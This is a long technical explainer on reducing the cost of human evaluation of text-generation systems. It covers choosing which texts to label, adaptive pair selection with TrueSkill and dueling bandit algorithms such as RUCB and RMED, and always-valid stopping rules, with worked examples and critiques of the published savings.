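An evaluator can get such ranges directly from the corrected tests. If three of ten systems are significantly better than system X and four are significantly worse, X ranks between fourth and sixth. These ranges may be safer than bootstrap rank intervals when several systems are nearly equal, because small chance differences can then determine the order in most draws.

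Groups of tied systems can overlap. System A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A is significantly better than C. Giving each system a range of ranks can show this overlap, which a single ranked list can't.

A tie doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. If each system wins half of 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 36% to 64%, so one of them could still be much better. With 1,000 votes it runs from 47% to 53%, which rules out all but a small difference.

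## Choosing which texts to label

The sample sizes above assume that the evaluator draws articles at random. If some articles separate the systems better than others, labelling those could give the same ranking with fewer judgements. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, treat this as an optimization problem. From a full set $X$ of instances, the evaluator chooses the subset $Y$ that is most useful within the annotation budget $B$:

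$$\max_{Y \subseteq X} \sum_{x \in Y} U(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in Y} c(x) \le B$$

Here $U(x)$ is how much instance $x$ helps to rank the systems, and $c(x)$ is what it costs to label. If all instances cost the same, the evaluator sorts them by usefulness and works down the list until the budget runs out. Adding up usefulness ignores overlap between instances, although a second article about the same swimming pool probably adds less than the first. Zouhar and colleagues accept this simplification because methods that allowed for overlap did no better in their experiments.

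Researchers test a selection method, or selector, on old evaluations in which people judged every instance. They compute one ranking from the subset and another from the full set, and measure how closely the two match. Zouhar and colleagues use soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how certain each ranking is. For every pair of systems $i$ and $j$, they calculate the p-value of a test of whether $i$ is better than $j$, once on the full set and once on the subset:

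$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(1 - \left|p^{X}_{ij} - p^{Y}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

If the p-value is 0.02 on the full set and 0.10 on the subset, the pair scores 0.92. If the subset gives strong evidence for the opposite order, with a p-value of 0.98, the pair scores 0.04.

### Random and stratified samples

Most researchers who report their method sample at random. Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Random*, searched 1,404 papers from three conferences and found 270 in which people had judged only part of a data set. Of these, 61% used random sampling and the other 39% gave no method. Ruan and colleagues also drew five random samples from each of 16 data sets, and for 14 of the data sets the samples produced different rankings of the systems. These differences may be small, because one swap between two nearly equal systems is enough to make two rankings different.

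Random sampling is hard to beat for several reasons. It includes each kind of article roughly in proportion, even kinds the evaluator has not thought of. It does not depend on an automatic metric, so a metric's mistakes can't distort the sample. Many pairs of systems also differ enough in quality that almost any subset ranks them correctly. In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, random subsets containing 5–50% of the texts had an average soft pairwise accuracy of 91.6%, which left little room for improvement.

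In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the articles into groups, such as topics, and draws a random sample of fixed size from each. Suppose half the articles are court rulings, on which system A wins 80% of comparisons, and half are football reports, on which it wins 40%. A's overall win rate is then 60%, and a random sample of 100 articles estimates it with a standard error of 4.9 points. With exactly 50 articles of each kind, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, about the same reduction as adding 20 articles to the random sample. The gain is modest even though the two topics differ a lot, because most of the variation is within each topic.

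In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías Fuentes, Foster and colleagues combined stratified sampling with a correction based on automatic metrics. At best, this reduced the average error of estimated scores by 20% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 56% more texts to achieve the same reduction. The result concerns the accuracy of scores, not rankings.

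An evaluator who wants a result for the whole collection should sample from each group in proportion to its size. Zouhar and colleagues instead took equal numbers from each domain, such as news and chat. Random sampling within these domains scored 91.3%, no better than random sampling without them.

### Five ways to estimate usefulness

Zouhar and colleagues compare five selectors. Let $s_m(x)$ be an automatic metric's score for the text that system $m$ generated for instance $x$, and let $\bar s(x)$ be their average over all $M$ systems.

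**Low average score** selects the instances that appear hardest for the systems:

$$U(x) = -\bar s(x)$$

**Metric variance** selects instances on which the systems' scores differ most:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(s_m(x) - \bar s(x)\right)^2$$

**Metric consistency** selects instances on which the metric ranks the systems in the same order as it does over the whole set. It is the Spearman correlation between the systems' scores on one instance and their total scores $S_m$:

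$$U(x) = \rho\big((s_1(x), \dots, s_M(x)),\ (S_1, \dots, S_M)\big)$$

**Output diversity** needs no quality metric. It selects instances for which the systems wrote the most different texts, since judging three copies of the same summary can't show which system is better:

$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,\,m'} \text{sim}\big(m(x),\, m'(x)\big)$$

The similarity usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

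**Item response theory** comes from educational testing, where it helps examiners find questions that separate strong students from weak ones. Here systems take the place of students, and the model predicts the metric score of system $m$ on instance $x$:

$$\hat s_m(x) = \frac{c_x}{1 + e^{-a_x(\theta_m - b_x)}}$$

The model estimates the ability $\theta_m$ of each system and three properties of each instance: its difficulty $b_x$, its highest achievable score $c_x$, and its discriminability $a_x$, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose two systems with abilities of −0.2 and 0.2 are scored on an instance with $b_x = 0$ and $c_x = 1$. If $a_x = 3$, their predicted scores are 0.35 and 0.65. If $a_x = 0.5$, they are 0.48 and 0.52, so the instance hardly helps to tell the systems apart.

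Zouhar and colleagues measure an instance's usefulness by multiplying its discriminability, $a_x$, by its difficulty, $b_x$. This seems questionable because easy instances have a negative $b_x$, so an easy instance that separates the systems well ranks below an equally easy one that doesn't. The product reached 92.6%, while difficulty and discriminability alone both did worse than random sampling, at 89.0% and 88.7%. Fisher information, the usual measure of how much an exam question reveals about students' abilities, did about as well as the product, at 92.5%.

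The table applies variance and diversity to three invented articles, each with a summary from systems A, B and C.

| Article | Metric scores (A, B, C) | Variance | Similarity (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | 80, 70, 30 | 467 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.76 |
| Football match | 82, 80, 78 | 2.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.93 |
| Court ruling | 45, 35, 40 | 16.7 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.60 |

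The swimming-pool scores average 60, so their variance is $(20^2 + 10^2 + 30^2)/3 = 467$. The formula for the court ruling's diversity counts each pair of systems twice and compares each text with itself, which gives $-(3 + 2 \times 1.2)/9 = -0.60$.

An evaluator who can afford to label only one article would choose the one about the swimming pool if selecting by variance in metric scores, and the one about the court ruling if selecting by diversity among the summaries. The three summaries of the ruling are very different, but the metric gives them all similarly poor scores. If those scores are right, the evaluator will learn little from having people compare the summaries. But if the metric has missed a serious error in one of them, the ruling may be the most informative of the three articles to label.

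The swimming pool and the football match both have the maximum metric consistency of 1, because their scores follow the overall order of A, B, C. The court ruling has a consistency of 0.5. Consistency uses only the order of the scores, so the 2-point gaps in the football match count as much as the far larger gaps for the swimming pool.

### How much the selectors save

Zouhar and colleagues tested the selectors on translations in nine language pairs from the 2023 WMT competition (WMT23) and on SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries of 100 news articles. They used MetricX-23, a model trained on human ratings, as the metric for translations and G-Eval, a model judge, as the metric for summaries. The table shows how many instances each selector needs to match random sampling, as a percentage of the random sample's size. In the "source only" column, the selector receives the text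 to translate but no translations.

| Selector | WMT23 | WMT23, source only | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average score | 85.0% | 106.9% | 73.7% |
| Metric variance | 81.0% | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| Metric consistency | 71.4% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 78.7% | 88.7% |
| Item response theory | 87.2% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Metric consistency was the best selector on both data sets. About 143 texts chosen this way would be as useful as a random sample of 200. According to the paper's abstract, about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it, but the experiment compares each selector with a random sample of the same data.

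Item response theory saved almost no labelling on SummEval, probably because the model has to estimate three properties of every article from the scores of fewer than 20 systems. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The savings look smaller when expressed as accuracy. On WMT23, consistency raised soft pairwise accuracy from 91.6% to 93.4% and identified the best system 96.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for random sampling. The calculation may also overstate the savings. It uses the smallest subset that reaches the random sample's accuracy, and when accuracy fluctuates with subset size, a selector can reach that level early by chance.

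The results also vary between data sets. On SummEval, consistency beat random sampling on all four facets. But on the ten language pairs from WMT's 2024 competition, it lost to random sampling on six, and both averaged 90.7% accuracy. Output diversity did slightly better there, averaging 91.2%. So a new study may not save 29% of the judgements.

The quality of the metric matters too. Selectors that used BLEU or chrF, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text, did no better than random sampling and sometimes worse. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, was good enough to beat random sampling. Metric consistency benefits most from better metrics. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the metric with human scores, which no real evaluator has in advance, the accuracy of metric consistency rose to 96.2%, but variance did not improve. Word overlap can still measure how much the systems'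 texts differ from each other, and output diversity worked almost as well with BLEU as with embeddings (92.9% against 93.0%).

### Selecting before the outputs exist

Competition organizers may have to choose the texts before they know which systems will take part. Running every system on a very large set can also be too expensive. Zouhar and colleagues suggest two solutions.

One way to choose texts is to train a model on past evaluations to predict, from the source text alone, how useful a text will be to label. One such model was trained on about 50,000 source texts from competitions before 2023. Choosing texts by predicted diversity required 79% of the budget that random selection needed, almost as little as choosing by diversity measured on real translations. The method works only for texts like those in the training data, and it could not be tested on SummEval because 100 articles are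 too few for training.

The other solution is to run a few available systems and use their outputs in place of the other systems' outputs. With four randomly chosen translation systems, selecting texts by diversity scored 92.6% on the remaining systems, compared with 91.8% for random sampling. The confidence interval for random sampling was ±0.9 points, so this experiment doesn't clearly show an improvement. An evaluator who has neither outputs nor old evaluations can still group the source texts by content and take one from each group, which scored 92.3% on WMT23.

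### Cost and the hardest texts

Some texts take much longer to judge than others. In one translation study, annotators needed less than 10 seconds for some three-word segments and more than three minutes for some longer ones. A selection method that favours long texts can therefore use up the annotation budget on fewer instances. Zouhar and colleagues estimated the time for each instance from the length of its source text, then chose instances to maximize total usefulness within a fixed amount of time. The estimates were rough, and their correlation with the real times was only 0.24.

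Taking cost into account helped random sampling more than it helped any selector:

| Method | Ignoring cost | With estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Metric variance | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Metric consistency | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| Output diversity | 93.0% | 94.4% |

Random sampling that accounted for cost even beat every selector that ignored it, probably because it favoured short texts and so fitted more of them into the budget. If so, much of the available saving comes from choosing shorter texts. This would be risky for summaries, because a system that summarizes short news items well may fail on long reports. An evaluator who cares about both could set quotas by length and choose texts within each one.

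Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing the hardest texts, although choosing texts with low average scores worked well on SummEval. Hard texts usually take longer to judge, and a text that all systems fail on doesn't help rank them. Selecting texts by difficulty predicted from the source text required 7% more instances than random sampling. Choosing hard texts can also be unfair to particular systems, as explained below.

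### Selecting in batches

Ruan and colleagues look for texts that represent the full set instead of texts that separate the systems most. Their method also learns from the human ratings as they arrive. In their main experiment, it selects half of the instances in five equal batches:

1. **Predict quality.** An automatic metric scores all the systems' texts, and the program orders the instances by their average score. The metric is MoverScore, which compares a text with a reference by meaning.
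2. **Divide into buckets.** The program cuts this order into as many equal buckets as the batch needs instances. With 100 articles and batches of 10, the first bucket contains the 10 articles with the lowest predicted quality.
3. **Avoid redundancy.** It takes the first instance in each bucket unless the systems' texts for it share word pairs with texts already selected. In that case, it takes the nearest instance in the bucket without such an overlap. If all of them overlap, it takes the one that overlaps least.
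4. **Label.** People rate the systems' texts for the selected instances.
5. **Retrain.** A model learns to predict the human ratings from eight automatic metrics, reorders the remaining instances, and returns to step 2. The 90 remaining articles now form ten buckets of nine.

The buckets work much like the strata in stratified sampling, but they group texts by predicted quality instead of topic. Ruan and colleagues also want to stop researchers from drawing several random samples and keeping the one they like best. Their method prevents this by always selecting the same instances from the same data, although publishing a random seed before collecting judgements would prevent it too.

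They tested the method on 16 data sets covering summaries, translations, dialogue, stories and descriptions of images and videos. People had rated some of the data on several facets, which gave 44 rankings. With half of the instances labelled, the average Kendall's τ with the full ranking was 0.83 for their method and 0.68 for random sampling. Their method found the best system in 93% of cases, and random sampling found it in 76%.

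The method did not always beat random sampling. For the fluency of the SummEval summaries, its τ was 0.33, while three random samples scored 0.40, 0.35 and 0.52. For coherence in the same data, it scored 0.95 and random sampling scored 0.61. The method measures quality by adding up the ratings for all facets, so it makes one selection for all of them, and that selection may represent fluency poorly.

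Small changes to the method also had surprisingly large effects:

| Version | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Standard version, five batches | 0.83 |
| Four batches | 0.76 |
| Six batches | 0.72 |
| A different metric in step 1 (seven tried) | 0.64–0.79 |
| A different model in step 5 (eight tried) | 0.70–0.83 |
| No check for redundancy | 0.68 |

It is hard to see why five batches should be so much better than four or six. More likely, each version selects somewhat different texts, and the standard one did well by chance. The average over all the batch sizes tried, about 0.74, is perhaps a better guide to what a new user can expect. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because the standard version also beat random sampling at every other sampling rate from 10% to 90%. When the number of texts was fixed instead, its lead over random sampling ranged from almost nothing with 100 texts (0.751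 against 0.748) to 0.11 with 250.

The improvement may be mostly in ranking systems that are too close to tell apart. At the 5% significance level, Ruan and colleagues' selection preserved 60.3% of the information about significant differences between systems, compared with 59.9% for random sampling. When Zouhar and colleagues ran the method on WMT23, it scored 91.2%, slightly below random sampling.

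The method also requires annotators to finish one batch before the evaluator can choose the next, which is difficult if an outside company does the labelling. Ruan and colleagues say the method may not suit samples smaller than 50.

### Selecting for pairwise preferences

*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Sznajder and colleagues, 2024) describes DiffUse, a method for choosing which texts to label when pairwise preferences are used to find the better of two systems. For each article, a program turns the two systems' summaries into embeddings and subtracts one from the other to get a vector that represents how the summaries differ. If one system keeps leaving out costs and dates, for example, the vectors for those articles should be similar. The program groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are comparisons in the budget, and an annotator compares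 the two summaries of the most central article in each cluster.

The researchers tested the method on all 666 pairs of 37 models, using six collections of summaries and answers to questions. The method found the better model more often than random sampling did, and required up to 75% fewer preferences. But an automatic metric supplied the preferences, so the test didn't measure how much human work the method saves. Zouhar and colleagues tested a version for several systems on human ratings, where it scored 92.4%, compared with 91.6% for random sampling.

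DiffUse exaggerates the winner's lead, especially with few comparisons, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say this is how it finds the winner more often. A plausible cause is that every cluster gets one vote, however many articles it contains. When two summaries are nearly identical, their difference is close to zero, so these articles may end up in a few large clusters. Articles with very different summaries then get more than their share of the votes.

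Favouring articles whose summaries differ a lot helps only if the same system wins on both kinds of article. Suppose a set has 700 articles with similar summaries, on which system A beats system B in 40% of comparisons, and 100 with very different summaries, on which A wins 80%. A wins 45% overall, so B is the better system by win rate. If half of the selected articles come from the group of 100, A wins 60% of the votes and appears better. The evaluator might still prefer A if the large differences matter more to readers, but should not report 60% as its win rate on the full set.

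Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also suggest a rule for when to stop labelling. The evaluator starts with a few clusters and splits one at a time, collecting preferences for two new articles at each step. Labelling ends when the estimated risk of choosing the wrong system falls below a limit, such as 20%, or when the budget runs out. They call the risk estimate a heuristic. Its formula applies to random samples, but the articles are not selected at random. The method also has to select articles separately for each pair of systems, so with many systems the choice of which pairs to compare matters too.

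The more recent *All models are wrong, some are useful* reports an even larger reduction in labelling for classifiers. In tests with more than 1,500 models, its method reduced the number of labels needed to find the best classifier by up to 94%. This reduction is unlikely to carry over to generated text, because one correct label for a picture is enough to check every classifier's answer, while people have to read each system's summary separately.

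### What agreement with the full set proves

Like the 50-article test by Shaib and colleagues, these experiments treat the ranking from the full set as correct, so a selector that matches that ranking perfectly also repeats its mistakes. If the better system's true win rate is 55%, a full set of 100 articles ranks the wrong system first in about 16% of studies.

Agreement with the full set is also partly automatic, because the subset is part of it. If two systems are equally good, a random half of the articles has the same apparent winner as the full set about 75% of the time, and a random tenth does 60% of the time. Selectors and random sampling both benefit from this overlap, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them. But an accuracy of 93% doesn't mean that a ranking has a 93% chance of being right.

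A selector can also reproduce chance patterns in the full set. If the articles happen to suit system A, the metric will probably give A a high total, and metric consistency will then favour the articles on which A scores well. A stricter test would be to select a subset from one half of the articles and compare the resulting ranking with human judgements on the other half. Neither Zouhar and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues report such a test.

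Selecting articles by metric consistency can also bias the human results towards the system with the higher metric score. Suppose A and B are equally good and the metric scores each higher on half of the articles, but A has a slightly higher total. Metric consistency then selects only articles on which A scores higher. If people agree with the metric on 60% of articles, A wins 60% of the selected comparisons. With about 200 comparisons, this false lead will be statistically significant in roughly 80% of studies.

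The effect should be weaker with a dozen systems, since few articles will match the metric's order exactly, but it still makes significance tests on selected texts hard to interpret. On WMT23, subsets chosen by consistency separated the translation systems into 3.7 significantly different groups on average, compared with 2.6 for random subsets. Zouhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because it allows more claims about which system is better. But the tests assume a random sample, so the extra groups may partly result from the selection.

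Selected texts are even less suitable for estimating scores. Average scores from the selected subsets were about 3.5 to 7 times as far from the full set's averages as those from random subsets. Weighting the texts can correct this only if every text had a known chance of being selected, which isn't the case when the evaluator takes the top of a list.

### Which systems a selector may disadvantage

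Choosing hard texts is unfair when only some of the systems being compared are used to decide what is hard. Suppose an evaluator runs system A on 1,000 articles, picks the 100 on which A scores worst, and compares it with system B on those. The test then contains A's worst articles but leaves out most of B's. Similarly, Zouhar and colleagues warn that if the systems used for selection are all multilingual language models, the test will be harder for models of that kind. Selecting texts with a metric trained on human ratings of older systems can have a similar effect.

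Other systems may gain because the metric does not detect their errors. A metric that rewards smooth sentences could give all three summaries of the swimming-pool article about 80 points, including System C's, which falsely claims that the pool is closing for good. The variance is then close to zero, and the article drops out of the evaluation before anyone reads the summary. Human evaluation is supposed to find such errors. Selecting texts by output diversity does not require the quality metric, but it can miss the error too, since changing a few words may hardly change the embedding.

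Evaluators can reduce these risks by using either all of the systems' outputs for the selection or none of them. The outputs of a system added later played no part in the original selection, so the subset may suit that system better or worse than the others. A simple check is to repeat the selection several times, leaving out a different system's outputs each time, and count how many of the chosen texts change. This requires no additional human judgements.

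Using a selector for only part of the sample also seems sensible. With money for 200 articles, an evaluator could draw 100 at random, in proportion to topic and length, and choose the other 100 by output diversity. This gives up some of the possible saving, but the random half provides unbiased win rates and shows whether the selected half favours a particular system. If different systems clearly win in the two halves, the evaluator should report the result from the random half and read the selected texts to find out why.

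## Choosing which systems to compare next

An evaluator with several systems has to choose which pairs of systems to compare, as well as which articles to use. Comparing every pair equally often takes many judgements, because $k$ systems form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. At 194 comparisons per pair, enough to detect a 60% win rate, ten systems need 8,730 comparisons and 28 systems need 73,332. Many of these only confirm that good systems beat bad ones. Adaptive methods use the votes collected so far to choose the next pair, so that most comparisons go to pairs whose order is still in doubt.

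### Ranking all the systems

TrueSkill is a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games on the Xbox. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, adapted it to translation systems. Each system has a mean $\mu$, the current estimate of its quality, and a variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty of that estimate. When system 1 beats system 2, the means change:

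$$\mu_1 \leftarrow \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_2 \leftarrow \mu_2 - \frac{\sigma_2^2}{c}\,v$$

The factor $v$ is large when the result is surprising and close to zero when it isn't, and $c$ grows with the uncertainty about both systems. Each comparison also reduces both variances. An unexpected win by a little-tested system therefore changes the ranking a lot, while another win by a known leader over a weak system barely changes it.

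To choose a pair, the program takes one system, such as the one with the largest variance, and draws an opponent with probability proportional to $e^{-|\mu_1-\mu_2|}$, so systems of similar quality are compared more often. With 13 French–English systems, the first fifth of the chosen pairs was spread almost evenly, while the last fifth consisted mostly of neighbours in the ranking.

With 400 comparisons, TrueSkill predicted 47.9% of new judgements correctly (win, loss or tie). Plain win rates needed 1,600 randomly chosen comparisons to match that. With 6,400 comparisons the difference was small: 49.5% for TrueSkill and 48.7% for win rates. The two methods differed in both the model and the choice of pairs, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction in comparisons came from choosing pairs well. WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016, according to Machine Translate's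 *Human evaluation metrics*.

Another approach is to choose the pair with the highest expected information gain, the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty about the scores. This isn't always the pair whose result is hardest to predict. If A and B are known to be equal, the next vote is completely unpredictable but provides no information about their scores. If A's true win rate against B is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, a vote provides 0.029 bits of information on average, compared with 0.014 bits if the two possibilities are 80% and 90%.

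*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing and Information Gain Maximization* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast version called ASAP, which chooses pairs in batches that link all the items, so several annotators can work at once. *GitRanking* (Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) uses ASAP to order 301 software topics from general to specific, and reports that a new topic needs only about 15 comparisons. A new summarizer would usually need more, because its win rate after 15 votes would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

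### Searching only for the winner

An evaluator who only needs the best system can save more comparisons by not ranking the rest. Dueling bandit algorithms are designed for this problem. Each round compares two options and reveals only which one won. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler has to find the best machine while paying to play.

Much of the research concerns search engines, where testing a poor option gives live users worse results. The algorithms therefore try to minimize regret, which is the Condorcet winner's average advantage over the two options compared. An evaluator who pays per judgement wants to minimize the number of comparisons instead, but the algorithms are still useful because they soon stop testing weak systems.

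Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, introduced an algorithm called RUCB. For every pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of how often system $i$ beats system $j$:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times they have met, $t$ is the current step, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the bonus added to the win rate.

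Suppose annotators have compared each pair of systems A, B and C 20 times. A beat B 13 times and C 17 times, and B beat C 14 times. At step 61 with $\alpha = 0.51$, the bonus is 0.32 for every pair:

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 + 0.32 = 0.97 | 0.85 + 0.32 = 1.17 |
| B | 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.67 | – | 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02 |
| C | 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.47 | 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 | – |

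RUCB then does the following:

1. **Choose a possible champion.** A system qualifies if all its optimistic estimates are at least 0.5. C fails because of its 0.47 against A. RUCB picks A or B at random.
2. **Choose the opponent with the best optimistic chance of beating the champion.** If the champion is A, this is B (0.67 against C's 0.47). If it is B, this is A (0.97 against C's 0.62).
3. **Collect one vote.** An annotator compares the two systems' texts for a random article, and the program updates the counts.

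The next comparison is therefore between A and B, whichever champion RUCB picks. If B wins, it will have beaten A in 8 of 21 comparisons, and its optimistic estimate will rise to 0.70. C can still qualify later, because the bonus grows with $t$ while a pair is not tested. Without further comparisons, C would qualify again at step 122, so a system that was unlucky early on gets another chance.

Once A is clearly ahead of both, RUCB starts comparing A with itself. That causes no regret on a live website, but an evaluator should skip such rounds.

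### How RMED differs

RMED (relative minimum empirical divergence) comes from Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. RUCB excludes a system on the strength of its results against one opponent, while RMED adds up the evidence from every opponent that is ahead of it:

$$I_i = \sum_{j \text{ ahead of } i} n_{ij}\, d(\hat p_{ij}), \qquad d(p) = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

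$\hat p_{ij}$ is the observed win rate of $i$ against $j$, and $d$ measures its distance from 50%. In the example, $I$ is 0 for A, 0.91 for B and 7.05 for C. Komiyama and colleagues interpret $e^{-I}$, which is 1 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.0009 for C, as a kind of likelihood that the system is the Condorcet winner. A system remains a candidate if its $I$ exceeds the lowest value by no more than a limit that grows with $\ln t$. With commonly used settings the limit is 5.02 here, so B stays and C drops out.

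The two algorithms would disagree if C had won 5 of 20 comparisons against each of the other systems. RUCB would keep C, since both optimistic estimates would be 0.57. RMED would exclude C, because the two moderately bad results add up to 5.23.

They also choose pairs differently. RMED goes through the candidates in turn and usually compares each with the current front-runner. If the front-runner is not ahead of that candidate but another system is, RMED instead compares the candidate with the system that has the clearest lead over it.

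Komiyama and colleagues also prove a minimum for the number of comparisons such a search needs. In the long run, using one opponent to rule out a system takes about $\ln T / d(p)$ comparisons, where $T$ is the total number of steps. For $T = 1{,}000$, that is 343 comparisons if the opponent wins 60% of the time and 36 if it wins 80%. The best opponent may therefore be a system other than the overall winner. If A beats B 60% of the time but D beats B 90% of the time, comparing B with D rules B out in far fewer comparisons. A variant called RMED2 looks for such opponents.

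### Tests on human judgements

Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, tested 13 dueling bandit algorithms on 13 sets of human judgements. Seven sets contained translations, three contained grammar corrections, and the other three contained paraphrases, descriptions generated from data, and TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. Each set covered 7 to 28 systems. They ran each algorithm 200 times and recorded how many comparisons it took until at least 190 runs produced the right winner.

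RMED did best overall and needed 80% fewer comparisons on average than uniform sampling, which compares all pairs equally often. The saving ranged from 40% to 97%:

| Texts | Systems | Uniform | RUCB | RMED | Saved by RMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translations | 14 | 2,837 | 1,655 | 1,707 | 40% |
| TL;DR summaries | 11 | 5,893 | 1,647 | 1,162 | 80% |
| Turkish–English translations | 9 | 19,479 | 3,125 | 2,028 | 90% |
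| Descriptions generated from data | 16 | 65,739 | 10,924 | 3,753 | 94% |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 41,149 | 24,132 | 97% |

When Mohankumar and Khapra varied the number of paraphrase systems, the number of comparisons needed to find the best one grew quadratically with uniform sampling and linearly with RMED. But finding the best of 14 Finnish–English systems took far fewer comparisons than finding the best of nine Turkish–English ones, probably because the top Finnish–English systems were further apart in quality.

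The number of comparisons needed also depends on the algorithm. RMED needed the fewest on only six of the 13 sets. Interleaved Filter, an older algorithm, needed more than uniform sampling on 12 of the 13, and it needed 70,071 on the TL;DR summaries.

These algorithms normally wait for each answer before choosing the next pair, which would be impractical with many annotators working in parallel. Mohankumar and Khapra simulated delayed answers on one set of translations and found that the number of judgements RMED needed hardly changed.

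### Letting a metric answer some questions

Mohankumar and Khapra also tried three ways to replace some of the human answers with a metric's predictions:

- **Random mixing** uses the metric's prediction for a random share of the comparisons.
- **Uncertainty-aware selection** asks a person only when the metric is unsure. The program runs the metric 20 times with random parts switched off and checks whether the predictions conflict.
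- **Elimination** drops systems before people judge anything, if even an optimistic reading of the metric's scores has them losing to too many others.

Combining the last two with RMED reduced the number of human judgements by a further 89% on average. The metric was Electra, a language model they had trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. For the descriptions generated from data, the number fell from 3,753 to 40. That is fewer than three judgements for each of the winner's 15 rivals, so the choice of winner must have depended mostly on the metric.

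The 89% also leaves out the human judgements used to train Electra, which ranged from 11,000 for the descriptions to 650,000 for translation. Only evaluators who already have such data would save any judgements.

On the TL;DR summaries, all ten existing metrics did worse than guessing, predicting 34–47% of the human choices when chance would give about 50%. There was also too little data to train Electra, so Mohankumar and Khapra left this set out of the 89% figure. A weak metric can increase the number of human judgements needed, because people have to correct its mistakes. With Bleurt, a metric trained on translation ratings, the combined method needed 9,995 human judgements for one set of grammar corrections, compared with 9,364 for RMED alone. Mohankumar and Khapra advise first checking a metric against a few hand-labelled examples, and using only human judgements if its accuracy is close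 to chance.

### What the savings do not cover

RMED finds the top system but gives little information about the others. It stops testing weak systems early, often after a run of chance losses, so their recorded win rates tend to be too low. TrueSkill and information gain are better choices for a full ranking.

RMED and RUCB also assume that a Condorcet winner exists. One did in all 13 sets, but an evaluator can't know this in advance. Some other algorithms look for the system that beats the most others. There is always at least one such system, though several may tie. One of these algorithms, Double Thompson Sampling, needed 1,354 comparisons on the TL;DR summaries, only slightly more than RMED, but on most of the other sets it needed several times as many.

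All 13 algorithms assume that preferences stay the same throughout the study. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for chatbots have been rising. A change in standards or annotators during an adaptive study affects some pairs more than others, because the method compares close pairs mostly towards the end. Mixing in some random pairs throughout would make such a change visible.

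The savings also depend on knowing the right answer. A figure like 1,162 is the number of comparisons after which 95% of simulated runs named the known winner. In a real study, the evaluator doesn't know the winner and has no signal to stop there. The winner used in the simulations may also be wrong, because the TL;DR set has 4,809 judgements for 55 pairs, or about 87 per pair, which leaves a standard error of about 5 points on each win rate.

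### When to stop

If two systems are equally good, an evaluator who checks the results regularly and stops once the 95% confidence interval for the leader's win rate excludes 50% will declare a winner more than 5% of the time. An ordinary interval has a 5% error rate only if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance, because every further check adds another chance of stopping on a false lead. With a check after every 20 votes up to 200, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 19%. With no upper limit on the number of votes, the evaluator is certain to declare one eventually.

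An always-valid interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true win rate at every check, however many there are. An evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. One way to construct such an interval starts from this ratio for a system with $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons:

$$M = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{w}}$$

The ratio $M$ measures how much better the votes fit an unknown win rate, with all values equally likely beforehand, than a win rate of 50%. If the systems are equally good, the chance that $M$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can stop once it does. To get the whole interval, the evaluator repeats the calculation with other win rates in place of 50% and keeps those for which the ratio is below 20.

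| Comparisons so far | Wins needed with one planned check | Wins needed when checking after every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 66 |
| 400 | 220 | 234 |
| 1,000 | 531 | 556 |

This method requires a somewhat larger lead at any given sample size, but it lets the evaluator stop early when the difference is large, for example after 20 wins in the first 25 comparisons.

With $k$ systems, the evaluator can stop once one system leads every other with $M$ of at least $20k$. For ten systems the threshold is 200, which takes 70 wins out of 100 against each opponent. A system that doesn't really beat all the others can meet this threshold only through a false lead over at least one of them. The chance of that is at most 1 in 200 for each of the ten systems, or at most 5% in total. The 5% bound holds however the program chooses the pairs, and even if there is no Condorcet winner. It assumes that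 the votes are independent, so it doesn't correct for a study in which three people with similar tastes cast all of them.

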